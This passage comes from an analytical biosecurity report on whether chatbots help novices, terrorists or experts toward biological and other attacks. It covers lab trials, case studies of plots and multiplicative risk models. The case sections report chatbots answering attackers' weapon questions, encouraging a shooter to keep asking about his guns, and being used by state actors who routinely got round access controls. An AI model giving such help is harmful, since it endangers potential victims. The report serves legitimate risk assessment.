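| Measuring small volumes | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

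The last row shows the main outcome, which the researchers had chosen in advance. Five people with only the web finished, compared with four who had models. If one more person with a model had finished, and one fewer without, the group with models would have done better.

Hong and colleagues had planned for far more successes, assuming in their calculations that 18.8% of the web-only group and 40.4% of the group with models would complete the core sequence. Other people's forecasts were also too high. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and people with a record of accurate forecasting before the results were known. The median forecasts were 12% without models and 27% with them. The virologists, who knew the work best, overestimated beginners the most, with forecasts of 30%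 and 40%.

The trial had so few successes that it could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The main result is therefore reasonable evidence against a very large effect but poor evidence against a moderate one.

### What the pooled estimate rules out

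The researchers combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which starts with a broad range of plausible effects and narrows it using the results. The model treats the tasks as related but not identical, so the results on one task inform the estimates for the others. It also accounts for differences in participants' ability. The researchers then used the model to predict the effect on a typical task of this kind, including tasks they had not tested.

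The best estimate was that having a language model makes success on such a task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so if the statistical model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% chance that the true ratio is in that range. If 20% of novices can do a task with the web, about 28% would succeed with a language model, but the figure could be as low as 15% or as high as 52%.

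A tripling is therefore unlikely, but the interval doesn't exclude a doubling or a small negative effect. The analysis gives an 85.5% probability that models help at least a little, which neither proves uplift nor shows that models make no difference. On computer-based tests, by contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that novices with models had 4.16 times the odds of a right answer, though the ratio of probabilities would be somewhat lower.

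Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and five tasks are not many for estimating a typical one. But other versions of the statistical model gave similar overall estimates, which is some evidence that the result doesn't depend on one choice of model.

The interval also applies to only a single task. Active Site notes that the chance of completing a sequence is the product of the chances of completing each part. If a model made each of three independent tasks 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the whole sequence would be almost 2.9 times as likely to succeed. The trial's estimate for the core sequence was lower, at 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, but a small advantage at each stage could matter more in a longer project.

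No participant carried out such a project from start to finish. The researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, simplified the cloning, and set the stages as separate tasks. Even the nine people who completed the core sequence did not show that they could set up a laboratory or build a virus by themselves.

### Where the models helped

The clearest gain was in cell culture, where people with models succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. Of the people with models, 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80% and 63%, and the difference was significant. That comparison is less reliable, because dropping people who missed sessions can make the two groups less alike. The researchers also tested cell culture and three other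 tasks separately, without adjusting for the greater chance of a false positive.

People with models also got further into the tasks they failed to finish. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of those steps, a larger share of the group with models succeeded. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because people had to pass the earlier steps of a task to reach the later ones, so an early lead shows up again at later steps. A separate analysis estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that models helped people get further. The models seem to have been most useful for getting started, when a beginner has to work out what the task involves and what to ask for.

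Participants with models sent them an average of 23 prompts a day, but both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without models became more convinced that a model would have helped them. Demonstrations may teach some laboratory skills, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, better than written explanations do.

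Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, said the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong" (Hindustan Times, *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*). People with models requested their first materials sooner than people without them, but weren't noticeably better at requesting the right ones.

### Why the cloning attempts failed

Cloning was the only task on which people with models did slightly worse than people without them. In the original data, 60 of the 77 people with models requested materials, 56 of those requested the right components, and only 12 completed the task. That 44 people requested the right components and still failed suggests that the main obstacle was a lack of hands-on skill, and that a model with better information would not have helped them much.

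In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND published a different account. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, compared the original data with participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. Many people had requested several components, including the right ones, and had then used the wrong ones. The researchers recounted according to what each person used in their last attempt:

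| Stage | People remaining | People lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Had access to models | 77 | – |
| Requested materials | 60 | 17 |
| Used the right components | 33 | 27 |
| Also used the right method | 29 | 4 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 17 |

Of the 65 people who did not complete the task, 31 had used the wrong components or the wrong method. Only 17 had chosen both correctly and then failed at the hands-on step. The success rate at that step was therefore up to 12 out of 29 (41%), rather than the 12 out of 56 (21%) based on the original figures.

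The 41% is probably too high an estimate for the whole group, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful workers. Some of those who chose wrongly would have failed at the lab work anyway. Still, most of the people once counted as evidence of poor practical skill never made an attempt that could have worked.

Wrong advice from the models probably caused much of the failure, but the counts of wrong choices alone can't separate a person who followed bad advice from one who misread or ignored good advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice and concluded that these mistakes may partly explain the low uplift. Hong and colleagues had also noticed that models often produced wrong sequences and suggested the wrong materials.

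If all 31 people had chosen correctly and 41% of them had succeeded, there would have been about 13 more successes, and the success rate with models would have risen from 16% to roughly 32%. If they had succeeded only half as often, the rate would have been about 24%. Both figures are higher than the web-only group's 18%, so with correct advice, people with models might have done better at cloning than that group instead of slightly worse.

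The models gave so little uplift partly because they often failed to supply correct information. The overall result therefore can't show that information is unimportant, and it is weak evidence of what good advice would achieve.

However, the right choice depended on the particular components in the laboratory's stock, and someone had to examine them to work it out. Knowledge tests don't measure that kind of information, and no textbook or search engine could have supplied it. 1a3orn's argument that people can find the same facts elsewhere therefore doesn't apply to this step, although a person could have learned from public sources how to work out the answer. A model could also recall every relevant fact in a textbook and still choose the wrong components. For this step, the ability to apply general knowledge to a specific problem mattered more than recall.

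### Newer models on the same questions

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes that the mid-2025 models made. The 2026 models also give better advice when prompts are badly written, which matters for novices because they often don't know which details to include. The researchers expect that a trial with newer models could find more uplift.

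The replay is good evidence that the models' advice has improved, but it doesn't show that participants would have done better in the laboratory. They wrote their questions while talking to older models. Given a better first answer, they might still have misunderstood it, and they would have asked something different next. It is also unclear whether better answers would help the 17 people who never requested any materials, or the 17 who chose correctly but failed at the laboratory work.

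Choosing components was also a task that suited the models. Rodriguez and colleagues picked it partly because they expected models to give correct advice when they had enough context, and because the outcome was easy to check. Progress on a task that someone can do entirely on a computer doesn't show that models have improved as much at helping a beginner who has contaminated a dish of cells and doesn't know how it happened.

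Failures at other stages would still limit how many people finish. If better advice doubled the success rate in cloning and changed nothing else, the share of people completing the core sequence could rise from about 5% to about 10%, assuming success at each task is independent. That would be a large relative gain, but about nine in ten would still fail, and a trial of the same size would probably not detect the difference.

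On the other hand, even the original models might have been able to help the participants more than they did. Luca Righetti, another senior author of the trial, argues in an essay for the research organisation METR (2026) that many people may be slow to learn how to use AI well. For example, 40% of the participants with models never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have helped a model to diagnose a problem. But participants who uploaded more images or used the models more heavily were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. Righetti accepts that researchers don't yet know whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the effect that models have outside the trials.

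### How long laboratory skills take to learn

The 17 people who failed at the bench may have lacked tacit knowledge. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, an article for SecureBio, describe three kinds:

- Weak tacit knowledge is expert judgement that someone could write down but usually hasn't, or that is hard to find. An experienced technician may know that one machine always runs hot, for instance.
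- Somatic tacit knowledge is physical skill, such as a steady hand or a feel for how hard to press.
- Communal tacit knowledge belongs to a group whose members each know part of how to do something.

A language model can help most with weak tacit knowledge, because an expert may have written the judgement down. It can describe a physical skill, but the user still has to practise. Communal tacit knowledge is probably the hardest kind for a person working alone to acquire, and it was important in the state weapons programmes that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied. A model might replace some of a missing colleague's knowledge, but no laboratory trial has tested this directly.

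Jia and colleagues think it matters more how long a skill takes to learn than why it is hard to describe. Their estimates draw on the SecureBio scientists' roughly 60 years of combined laboratory experience:

| Skill | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Following a whole procedure correctly and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
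| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Working out the cause of an undocumented failure | Years |

They argue that people who describe a single "tacit knowledge barrier" confuse the first few skills with the last. They think the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational skills, so a lack of laboratory experience is weak protection. They note that US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that around 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition in engineering biological systems.

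Those numbers show that the skills are common, but not that people can learn them alone. Students have teachers, and a person planning an attack would have to avoid attracting a teacher's attention. Active Site's web-only group is a better test, because its members had no teacher and no model. More than half succeeded at cell culture, though the researchers had expected it to be difficult because a mentor usually teaches beginners sterile technique and what healthy cells look like.

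The same group's results also support the critics, since only 12% succeeded at virus production and fewer than 7% completed the core sequence, even with free materials and unlimited attempts. The eight weeks amounted to 156 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work, so some of those who failed might have succeeded with more time. Jia and colleagues themselves allow months for a whole procedure in their estimates. The trial supports their claim about basic techniques better than any claim that a novice could quickly combine them.

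Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that getting from genetic material to a deadly virus is not simple. According to the article, people can't learn how to troubleshoot a delicate experiment from a textbook alone. Hong and colleagues, like Gopal and colleagues before them, suggest that novices may also fail to recognise a model's wrong answers.

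Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at RAND, places less weight on laboratory skill alone. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), she describes getting information from a model as "one small step" on a long pathway to an attack. Jia and colleagues' view is compatible with hers, since basic skills can be easy to learn while a whole attack remains difficult. Guerra wants defences at every stage because any one may fail.

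The disagreement is mainly about whether a dangerous outcome requires expert judgement or only competent routine work. Researchers can't ask novices to make something dangerous, so they have to use harmless substitutes. Active Site acknowledges that the virus it used is generally considered easier to produce than influenza. A high success rate with a substitute would not show that the same people could make a dangerous agent. A low rate is more informative, but only about people with the same amount of time and help.

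### The trials that are missing

As of late November 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial that compares novices using 2026 models with novices using only the web, or one that compares experts working with and without a model. The first gap matters because models have improved since the summer of 2025, and the second because experts can already do much of what novices find difficult.

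The UK's AI Security Institute has reported more worrying results than Active Site. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute found that non-experts using models were almost five times as likely to write a feasible procedure for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. That figure covers only written procedures, although the institute tested the capability in a real laboratory. Its internal studies also found that novices with access to a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. That alone doesn't show that the model helped, since novices may also succeed without one, as more than half of Active Site's web-only group did at cell culture.

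Hong and colleagues list earlier laboratory studies that had ten or fewer participants, lasted only a short time, or both. The list includes the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, work by Anthropic, and the Los Alamos pilot. These studies show that some novices can do some of the work, but they can't give a reliable estimate of how much a model helps.

Developers have begun to test models in simulated laboratories. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one such test, which measures how much of a laboratory workflow an OpenAI model can carry out on its own. In another test, the model has to predict whether unpublished experiments supported a hypothesis. This test uses 21 results that seven academics have not shared publicly, so the model can't simply recall the answers. Such tests come closer to measuring expert judgement than a quiz does,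 but they don't show whether a person could get the experiment to work.

Trials with people take longer than developers usually allow. Righetti writes that Active Site's trial needed four people's full attention for more than a year, and that four leading models came out while it was running. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million he gives for LAB-Bench, one of the biology knowledge tests. He thinks a shortage of skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money, and proposes running such trials about twice a year. Trials with experts would be even harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success is hard to define when the research is new.

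Active Site intends to repeat its trial. After seeing the 2025 results, the people surveyed by Parry and colleagues predicted that 7% of participants with models would complete the core sequence in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% by 2030 (median forecasts). Rodriguez and colleagues had not yet published their recount, which might have led some of those surveyed to predict higher percentages.

A repeat of the same size would have little chance of detecting such changes. Researchers would need well over 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%. They could learn more from fewer people by also recording what each participant chose and did at every step. In 2025, only 33 (55%) of the 60 people who requested materials used the right components in their last attempt. If better models raised that to 85%, a few dozen people in each group would probably be enough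 to detect the increase, and researchers could then see how many of them went on to succeed in the lab.

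## Recorded attacks and plots in which chatbots were used

The novices in these trials were volunteers who meant no harm. To learn about people who do mean harm, researchers rely on police statements, court documents, chat records and interviews. These sources show that attackers consult chatbots and what kinds of things they ask. They reveal much less about uplift, the difference a model makes to someone's chance of success, because nobody can observe the same attacker working without the model.

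### Twelve plots in Europe and North America

In October 2026 three researchers at the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute in The Hague, published *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, an analysis of twelve violent plots in which people had used AI chatbots. According to the analysis, at least eleven of the plots date from 2025 or later. Fifteen people took part in the plots. Six plots ended in attacks, which killed 12 people and injured at least 46. The plotters used ChatGPT in eight of the twelve.

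The researchers looked only in Europe and North America for terrorist and extremist plots in which generative AI played an operational part, for example in preparing an attack. They left out people who used AI only to make or spread propaganda, although they recognised that many extremists do this. The collection therefore doesn't measure how many extremists use chatbots.

The plotters wanted help with weapons, targets and manifestos, and some of them got encouragement. Only the help with weapons depends much on recall of harmful facts. Choosing a target takes maps and opening hours, which wouldn't count as hazardous on any knowledge test, and a manifesto takes writing ability. Encouragement isn't information, so 1a3orn's principle of substitution, which is to consider whether people could find the same information elsewhere, hardly applies to it. A search engine can lead a lonely person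 to an extremist forum, but it can't encourage them in conversation as a chatbot can.

Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) cites Broekaert and Webber, who also found that the number of plots involving commercial AI tools rose significantly during 2025. But the public was also using chatbots more, and the count can rise for that reason alone. For example, if police investigate 100 plots a year and the share involving a chatbot goes from 5% to 50%, the number of AI-assisted plots increases tenfold, even if the number of successful attacks stays at 20. Detectives have probably also become more likely to check a suspect's phone for chatbot history, which would also raise the count.

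Failed plots are also hard to interpret, because when police make an arrest before any attack, nobody can tell whether a chatbot had improved the plan. In late August 2026, Montreal police arrested a teenager suspected of planning a school attack, and they allege that he may have used AI to plan it. In May, French police had arrested a 27-year-old Tunisian man over an alleged plot against a museum or a Jewish site in Paris. Investigators said that AI had helped in the planning, according to NDTV.

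### Las Vegas, January 2025

On New Year's Day 2025 a US Army Special Forces soldier shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas, and the vehicle exploded. Seven people had minor injuries, and nobody else died. Las Vegas police said a few days later that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, guns and the law on fireworks. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him only information already available on the internet and had warned him against illegal activity.

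OpenAI was probably right about the information, though it had an interest in saying so. Shops and public authorities answer questions about what people may buy and where. The soldier also had years of military training, so he could do without a chatbot more easily than most people, though using one may have saved him some time. Because he died in the attack, no criminal trial has examined what he learned from the chatbot.

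### Florida State University, April 2025

The fullest record concerns the shooting at Florida State University on 17 April 2025, in which a gunman killed two people and injured six. Prosecutors have charged a student with the murders, and he has pleaded not guilty. A Mother Jones reporter obtained a year of his ChatGPT history and read all of his messages, more than 6,600 of them.

In the three hours before the shooting, the student asked eight questions about firearms and 11 about mass shootings, including how the public would react to an attack at the university. He asked when the student union was busiest. About three minutes before the attack began, he asked how to operate his shotgun.

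He could have found out all of this without a chatbot. Gun makers publish manuals, and a student can see when a campus building fills up. The shotgun he asked about failed, and he used a pistol instead. He had also asked about the pistol, so an answer may have saved him from a mistake, but reading the manual for a few minutes would have done the same.

The rest of the year's conversations may have strengthened his intentions, weakened them or made no difference, and the logs alone aren't enough to show which. In dozens of exchanges he wrote about loneliness, suicide and extremist violence. ChatGPT replied that terrorism was never justified and suggested crisis lines, but on the last morning it also invited him to keep asking about his guns. Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI in April 2026 and said that ChatGPT would be facing murder charges if it were a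 person. OpenAI denies the allegations. No court finding supports either side's account of what ChatGPT contributed.

Unlike the publisher of a manual, a chatbot company can also notice a dangerous user. OpenAI closed the account of a ChatGPT user in Canada who had discussed gun violence. Alarmed employees urged the company to tell the police, but in June 2025 it decided not to. In February 2026 the same person killed eight people and injured 27 others at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI said it discovered only afterwards that the attacker had been using a second account.

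Search companies keep records too, but a long conversation usually reveals more about someone's intentions than a few search terms. If the chatbot's company acts on what it sees, some attacks could be less likely than if the attacker had used a library. This benefit is lost when someone runs an open-weight model at home, because no company is monitoring the conversation.

### Palm Springs, May 2025

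On 17 May 2025 a man set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. Federal prosecutors then charged a second man with supplying him with bomb-making material. In an affidavit for that case, the FBI said records from an AI chat application showed the bomber asking about powerful explosions.

This case bears more directly on the dispute over recall than the Florida shooting does, because the bomber asked for harmful technical facts and then built a device that exploded. But people could buy such instructions by mail before the internet and find them online by the 1990s. The authorities also said the second man had bomb-making instructions of his own. The chatbot was probably one source among several, and it couldn't have supplied the material, which the bomber allegedly got from another person.

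The chatbot could still have provided uplift, for example by explaining part of a manual that the bomber had read but not understood. To check this, investigators would need the whole conversation and some idea of what he already knew. The second man died in custody in June 2025, before a trial could test the FBI's account.

### Red Fort, November 2025

A car exploded near the Red Fort in Delhi on 10 November 2025 and killed more than ten people, the most of any of these four attacks. This attack also has the least public evidence that a chatbot was used. McElroy (2026), in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*, reports a finding by Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorists' use of the internet, that the group responsible used ChatGPT to research bomb-making. Tech Against Terrorism describes the group as aligned with al-Qaeda. The group's engineer did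 the research and also used YouTube.

An outside organisation's claim is weaker evidence than a court's finding. If the claim is true, the engineer had more technical training than most people and less need for a patient explanation, and he might have managed with videos alone. The volunteers in Active Site's trial also relied on YouTube, and few people would conclude from an attacker's use of YouTube that video sites are a new danger.

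The engineer may still have learned something from ChatGPT that he had not found in a video, such as why an earlier attempt had failed. A dated list of his questions would help show this, especially if he moved from general questions to ones about a particular fault.

### Attackers who already had the means

The attackers in all four cases had weapons or bomb-making material, so 1a3orn's blocker principle is a weak reason to dismiss the chatbot's contribution. In the invented example near the start, better information added 0.8 percentage points to the overall chance of success, because few people could manage everything else. If 80% could, because they had the material and somewhere to work, the same improvement would add 32 points.

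The better objection to treating these attacks as evidence of uplift is that the attackers could have found the same information elsewhere. Answers to the questions about guns, crowds and fireworks were easy to find in public sources. The objection is less certain for the two bombings, because a beginner may not be able to tell which published instructions to trust, though it is unclear whether the chatbot was any more reliable.

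### What former members of Boko Haram reported

Antonia Juelich, a terrorism researcher at the University of Cambridge, interviewed former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist movement in north-east Nigeria, for *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI* (2026). She carried out 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 people from both of the group's factions, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. They said that the group had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek.

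The former members said that foreign operatives linked to Islamic State started training commanders in around 2023, and brought laptops and paid subscriptions with them. Both factions then set up special units, they said, to put fighters' questions about weapons, explosives, surveillance, drones and tactics to the chatbots. One commander told Juelich about a unit of 23 people working in a solar-powered room, according to NDTV's *God Helped Us, So Will AI*.

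Juelich explained that bomb-makers could tell a chatbot what materials they had and go back to it when they ran into a problem, so the answers suited their situation. Readers of manuals had no such help. If it worked as the former members claim, this is a better reason to expect uplift than a high score on a knowledge test, because these men had weapons, practical experience and colleagues to correct them. They also had many of the same facts from other sources, since Boko Haram had been making bombs for years before ChatGPT existed.

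This evidence is only as reliable as the interviews. Juelich had worked on the group for almost a decade, and she said in Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* that getting people to talk had taken a lot of trust-building. But former members may still exaggerate, repeat stories they have heard or tell an interviewer what seems to interest her.

*Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs*, an article in the Nigerian newspaper Premium Times, draws on a review of Juelich's 93-page study. The newspaper found no platform records or forensic evidence linking Boko Haram to the chatbots, and no indication of whether the companies had confirmed any use. Juelich acknowledged that she could not corroborate several of the claims. She also cautioned that her study shows former members thought AI made the group more capable, but cannot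 establish whether it did.

Despite these limits, a person who sat in a training session can reliably report that it took place, and the accounts of several people from two rival factions make it likely that Boko Haram did use chatbots. Fighters are much less able to judge what would have happened without them. One former member told Juelich that the group used to send 200 fighters on an attack, of whom 60 might die, until it learned the value of smaller units from AI. The commanders might have learned this from their heavy losses without AI. He gave no casualty figures for the smaller units, so we can't tell how much the change helped.

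When the Nigerian army dug trenches around its bases, the group asked a chatbot how to get motorcycles across them. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that eighteen fighters died while practising and eight made the jump. If those were all the fighters who tried, about seven in ten died in training. Someone who heard only about the eight could easily have counted the episode as a success.

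"We believe it knows everything," one former member told Juelich. A person who believes that is unlikely to notice a model's mistakes.

The age of the evidence also matters, and published accounts disagree about when the interviews took place. Small Wars Journal dates most of them to 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025, while Premium Times dates them to 2025 and 2026. ADF Magazine reports that the people she interviewed were last involved with the group in 2024. If so, they are describing models that are now at least two years old. Newer models recall more facts and give better advice, but their safeguards have also changed, so the group could find today's models more or less useful.

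An article in Small Wars Journal concludes that AI is "automating operational planning" and decision-making in terrorist groups. This goes further than Juelich's evidence, in which former members described commanders who asked for advice and then gave the orders themselves. Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University, calls AI a "force multiplier" that improves what groups can already do and is less likely to produce new kinds of attack. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, published by CSIS, a research centre in Washington, similarly predicts that the effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

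The interviews fit that view so far, because Boko Haram's use of AI remained conventional. Juelich thinks chemical and biological weapons are still a concern, since some former members said the group had considered weapons that could cause mass casualties. Such interest makes an attempt more likely but doesn't guarantee success, as Aum Shinrikyo found.

### Trained researchers and dangerous viruses

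In a rare disclosure in September 2026, Anthropic reported that between December and August it had disrupted five attempts to use its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in two of these cases, researchers wanted Claude's help with gain-of-function research on dangerous viruses. In such research, scientists enhance a pathogen to study it and its potential to cause a pandemic.

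Anthropic described the cases as evidence of significant research efforts associated with "state actors of concern", "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude". It said such actors routinely got round its access controls. It also admitted that intent is hard to determine, because scientists do similar work for beneficial purposes and sophisticated users can hide their motives. Nobody outside the company appears to have checked its reading of the cases.

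Even so, the account is a reason to pay more attention to experts. Most of the argument about recall has concerned novices, who lack the laboratories, materials and practical skill that a trained virologist at an institute has. The main thing such an expert lacks could be advice on a specific problem, as it could be for a bomber who already has the explosives. OpenAI's early trial also provided weak evidence that experts gain more from a model than students do.

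Recall of published facts would probably help an expert very little, because a virologist knows the basic facts and can find the relevant papers. Experts in a state programme also have colleagues to consult. They might benefit from help with analysing results, comparing designs or working out why an experiment failed, but a multiple-choice test like WMDP doesn't directly measure a model's ability to do these things. If the threat comes mainly from experts, a high score on such a test is even less informative than if it came mainly from novices, and the lack of laboratory trials with experts matters more.

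Many specialists remain more worried about people with less skill. The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed more than 100 national security experts, and 70% thought that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two or three years. Bettelheim and Owens report that the experts saw the main threat as AI lowering the barrier for less-skilled actors and states. These are opinions, not measurements, but they are compatible with Anthropic's cases. There are far more novices than virologists, so a tiny gain for each novice could add up to as much risk as a large gain for a few experts.

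Five cases from one company can't show whether novices or experts matter more. Anthropic can report only on its own users, and only on those it notices. A novice whose first crude question is refused may give up or try another chatbot, and the company could mistake the question for curiosity. Someone who returns for weeks with detailed requests about a particular virus gives investigators much more evidence. Experts may therefore make up a larger share of the cases in a threat report than of the people who try. But they also have more plausible reasons for asking, which would make some of them harder to identify.

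### Cases without a comparison group

None of these cases has a comparison group, and the reports mostly concern people who used AI. Journalists seldom mention when an attacker used only a search engine, because that is so ordinary. If 1,000 people planned attacks with a chatbot, another 1,000 used only the web, and 30 in each group succeeded, the chatbot would have made no difference. But the public would read about 30 attacks that involved AI and almost nothing about how the other 30 attackers did their research.

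Tests of whether chatbots refuse harmful requests don't fill this gap. According to ICCT, Tech Against Terrorism put terrorism-related requests to 27 models and judged that a third of them gave helpful responses. The US Government Accountability Office reported in November 2026 that four popular chatbots had supplied information that could help someone plan an attack. The office did not measure whether the chatbots offered any advantage over a web search, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026).

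Bad advice is also much harder to detect than good advice. If a chatbot enables 20 people to carry out attacks they would otherwise have bungled, and misleads 20 others who would otherwise have succeeded, its net effect on the number of attacks is zero. But police would find 20 attackers with apparently useful conversations on their phones, and might never hear of the other 20, some of whom gave up without breaking anything or telling anyone. The fighters who died jumping trenches are known only because former comrades described what happened.

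The same gaps can hide real uplift. Police may not recover a conversation that the attacker deleted. Investigators could also mistake a chatbot's help for the attacker's own skill, particularly if the attacker was already an expert. Companies can search their own records after an attack, as OpenAI did in Florida, but only for models that run on their servers. Someone who uses an open-weight model on a home computer leaves no such record, and if the computer is missing or encrypted, the attack may never appear in a list of cases involving AI.

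## Risk models and expert forecasts that turn a score into a chance of harm

Recorded attacks are too few and too unevenly reported to show how much a chatbot changes an attacker's chances, so some researchers estimate the change instead. They divide an attack into steps, judge how likely someone is to get through each one, and work out how the overall chance of success changes when a language model makes a step easier. Others ask experts to estimate the overall risk. Unlike a knowledge test, both methods produce an estimate of harm, but they depend on judgements that are hard to check.

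### Multiplying the steps

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, described a biological attack as a chain that runs from a person's intention to a release. In between, as Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, summarise it, the person needs an idea, biological data and a living organism that they can grow and test. Anyone who fails at one step fails altogether, so the chances multiply:

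chance of success = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

expected successful attacks = number of people who try × chance of success

Each *p* is the chance of getting through one step for someone who has got through all the earlier ones.

Suppose, as an invented example, that one step is finding the facts and that the chances of success at all the other steps multiply to 0.003. Someone with a 0.9 chance of finding the facts on the web has an overall chance of 0.9 × 0.003 = 0.0027. A language model with perfect recall raises the 0.9 to 1 and the overall chance to 0.003, which is 1.11 times as high. If the person had only a 0.1 chance of finding the facts on the web, the model would raise the overall chance from 0.0003 to 0.003, a tenfold increase.

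The other steps cancel out of this ratio. If *p* is the chance that someone finds the facts with the web alone, a model's perfect recall can by itself multiply their chance of success by at most 1/*p*. A knowledge test doesn't measure *p*, so two models with perfect scores on different tests could have very different effects.

The number of extra successes still depends on the other steps. In 10,000 attempts, perfect recall would add three successes in the first case and 27 in the second.

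An attacker may need many facts, which makes *p* easy to overestimate. If a web user has a 90% chance of finding each of ten facts, and the chances are independent, they will find all ten only 35% of the time. Perfect recall could then multiply the chance of success by at most 2.9, rather than the 1.11 implied by a *p* of 90%. Trials give a rough idea of *p* for particular material. Novices with the web scored about 5% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which would limit the multiplier to about 20. They scored 58% on a task that came with the key paper, which would limit it to 1.7. But the virology questions were meant to be hard to look up, and the 58% is an average score, so neither figure is the chance of finding what a real attack requires.

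The limit also assumes that the language model does nothing except supply facts. Suppose the 0.003 comes from three further steps with chances of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and that a model makes each of them half as likely again to succeed. Suppose also that twice as many people try. Starting from the web user with a 0.9 chance of finding the facts, these invented figures give:

| Situation | Chance per attempt | Attempts | Expected successes |
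|---|---|---|---|
| Web only | 0.0027 | 1,000 | 2.7 |
| Perfect recall | 0.0030 | 1,000 | 3.0 |
| Perfect recall and help at the other steps | 0.0101 | 1,000 | 10.1 |
| The same, with twice as many people trying | 0.0101 | 2,000 | 20.3 |

Recall adds less than one success, while modest help at three other steps adds about seven. The last row assumes that newcomers are as able as the people who would have tried anyway. Someone who tries only because a chatbot made the project look easy may well be less able, and would add fewer successes.

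### Weak and powerful attackers

The chance of passing each step should be estimated for a particular kind of person, because multiplying averages across different kinds of people can give the wrong answer. Suppose half of all would-be attackers have a 90% chance at each of two steps and the other half have a 10% chance. The average chance at each step is 50%, and multiplying the two averages gives a 25% chance of passing both. In fact 41% would pass both, because those who pass the first step are mostly from the half with a 90% chance at the second.

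Sandberg and Nelson allowed for this by giving each attacker a level of "power", meaning resources and ability. More power raises the chance of success at every step, and the model includes a great many weak attackers and very few powerful ones. *Who Should We Fear More* concludes that if an attack did happen, a powerful attacker would probably be responsible. But when an attack takes fewer steps, weak attackers quickly become the more likely source.

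In a hypothetical example, 10,000 people each have a 10% chance of succeeding at each step, while a single well-equipped organisation has a 90% chance.

| Steps | Expected successes, 10,000 weak attackers | Expected successes, one organisation |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.01 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.73 |

A language model would therefore change the picture most if it let weak attackers skip several steps. Recalling facts removes one step at most.

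When some steps are harder than others, the hardest one limits attackers most, which is similar to 1a3orn's blocker principle. Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, thinks the hardest step by far is finding out how a newly designed organism would spread outside the laboratory. In his view, this depends mostly on the surroundings rather than the organism, so nobody can calculate it from the design. He compares the problem to solving y = x + 7 with no other information, which even a superintelligent AI couldn't do. He concludes that only well-resourced groups that intend harm could produce such an organism, and that governments should look for large secret programmes instead of restricting everyone's access to biotechnology.

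Montague presents this as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson, who he says attributed most of the danger to weak attackers. But they thought a powerful attacker was the more likely culprit when an attack takes many steps, so he disagrees with them less than he suggests. He estimates that the hard step is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier ones, but this range is a judgement, not a measurement. His argument covers only new organisms. Attackers understand a known disease better, but he points out that doctors do too, and may already have vaccines and treatments.

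### Putting estimates into the chain

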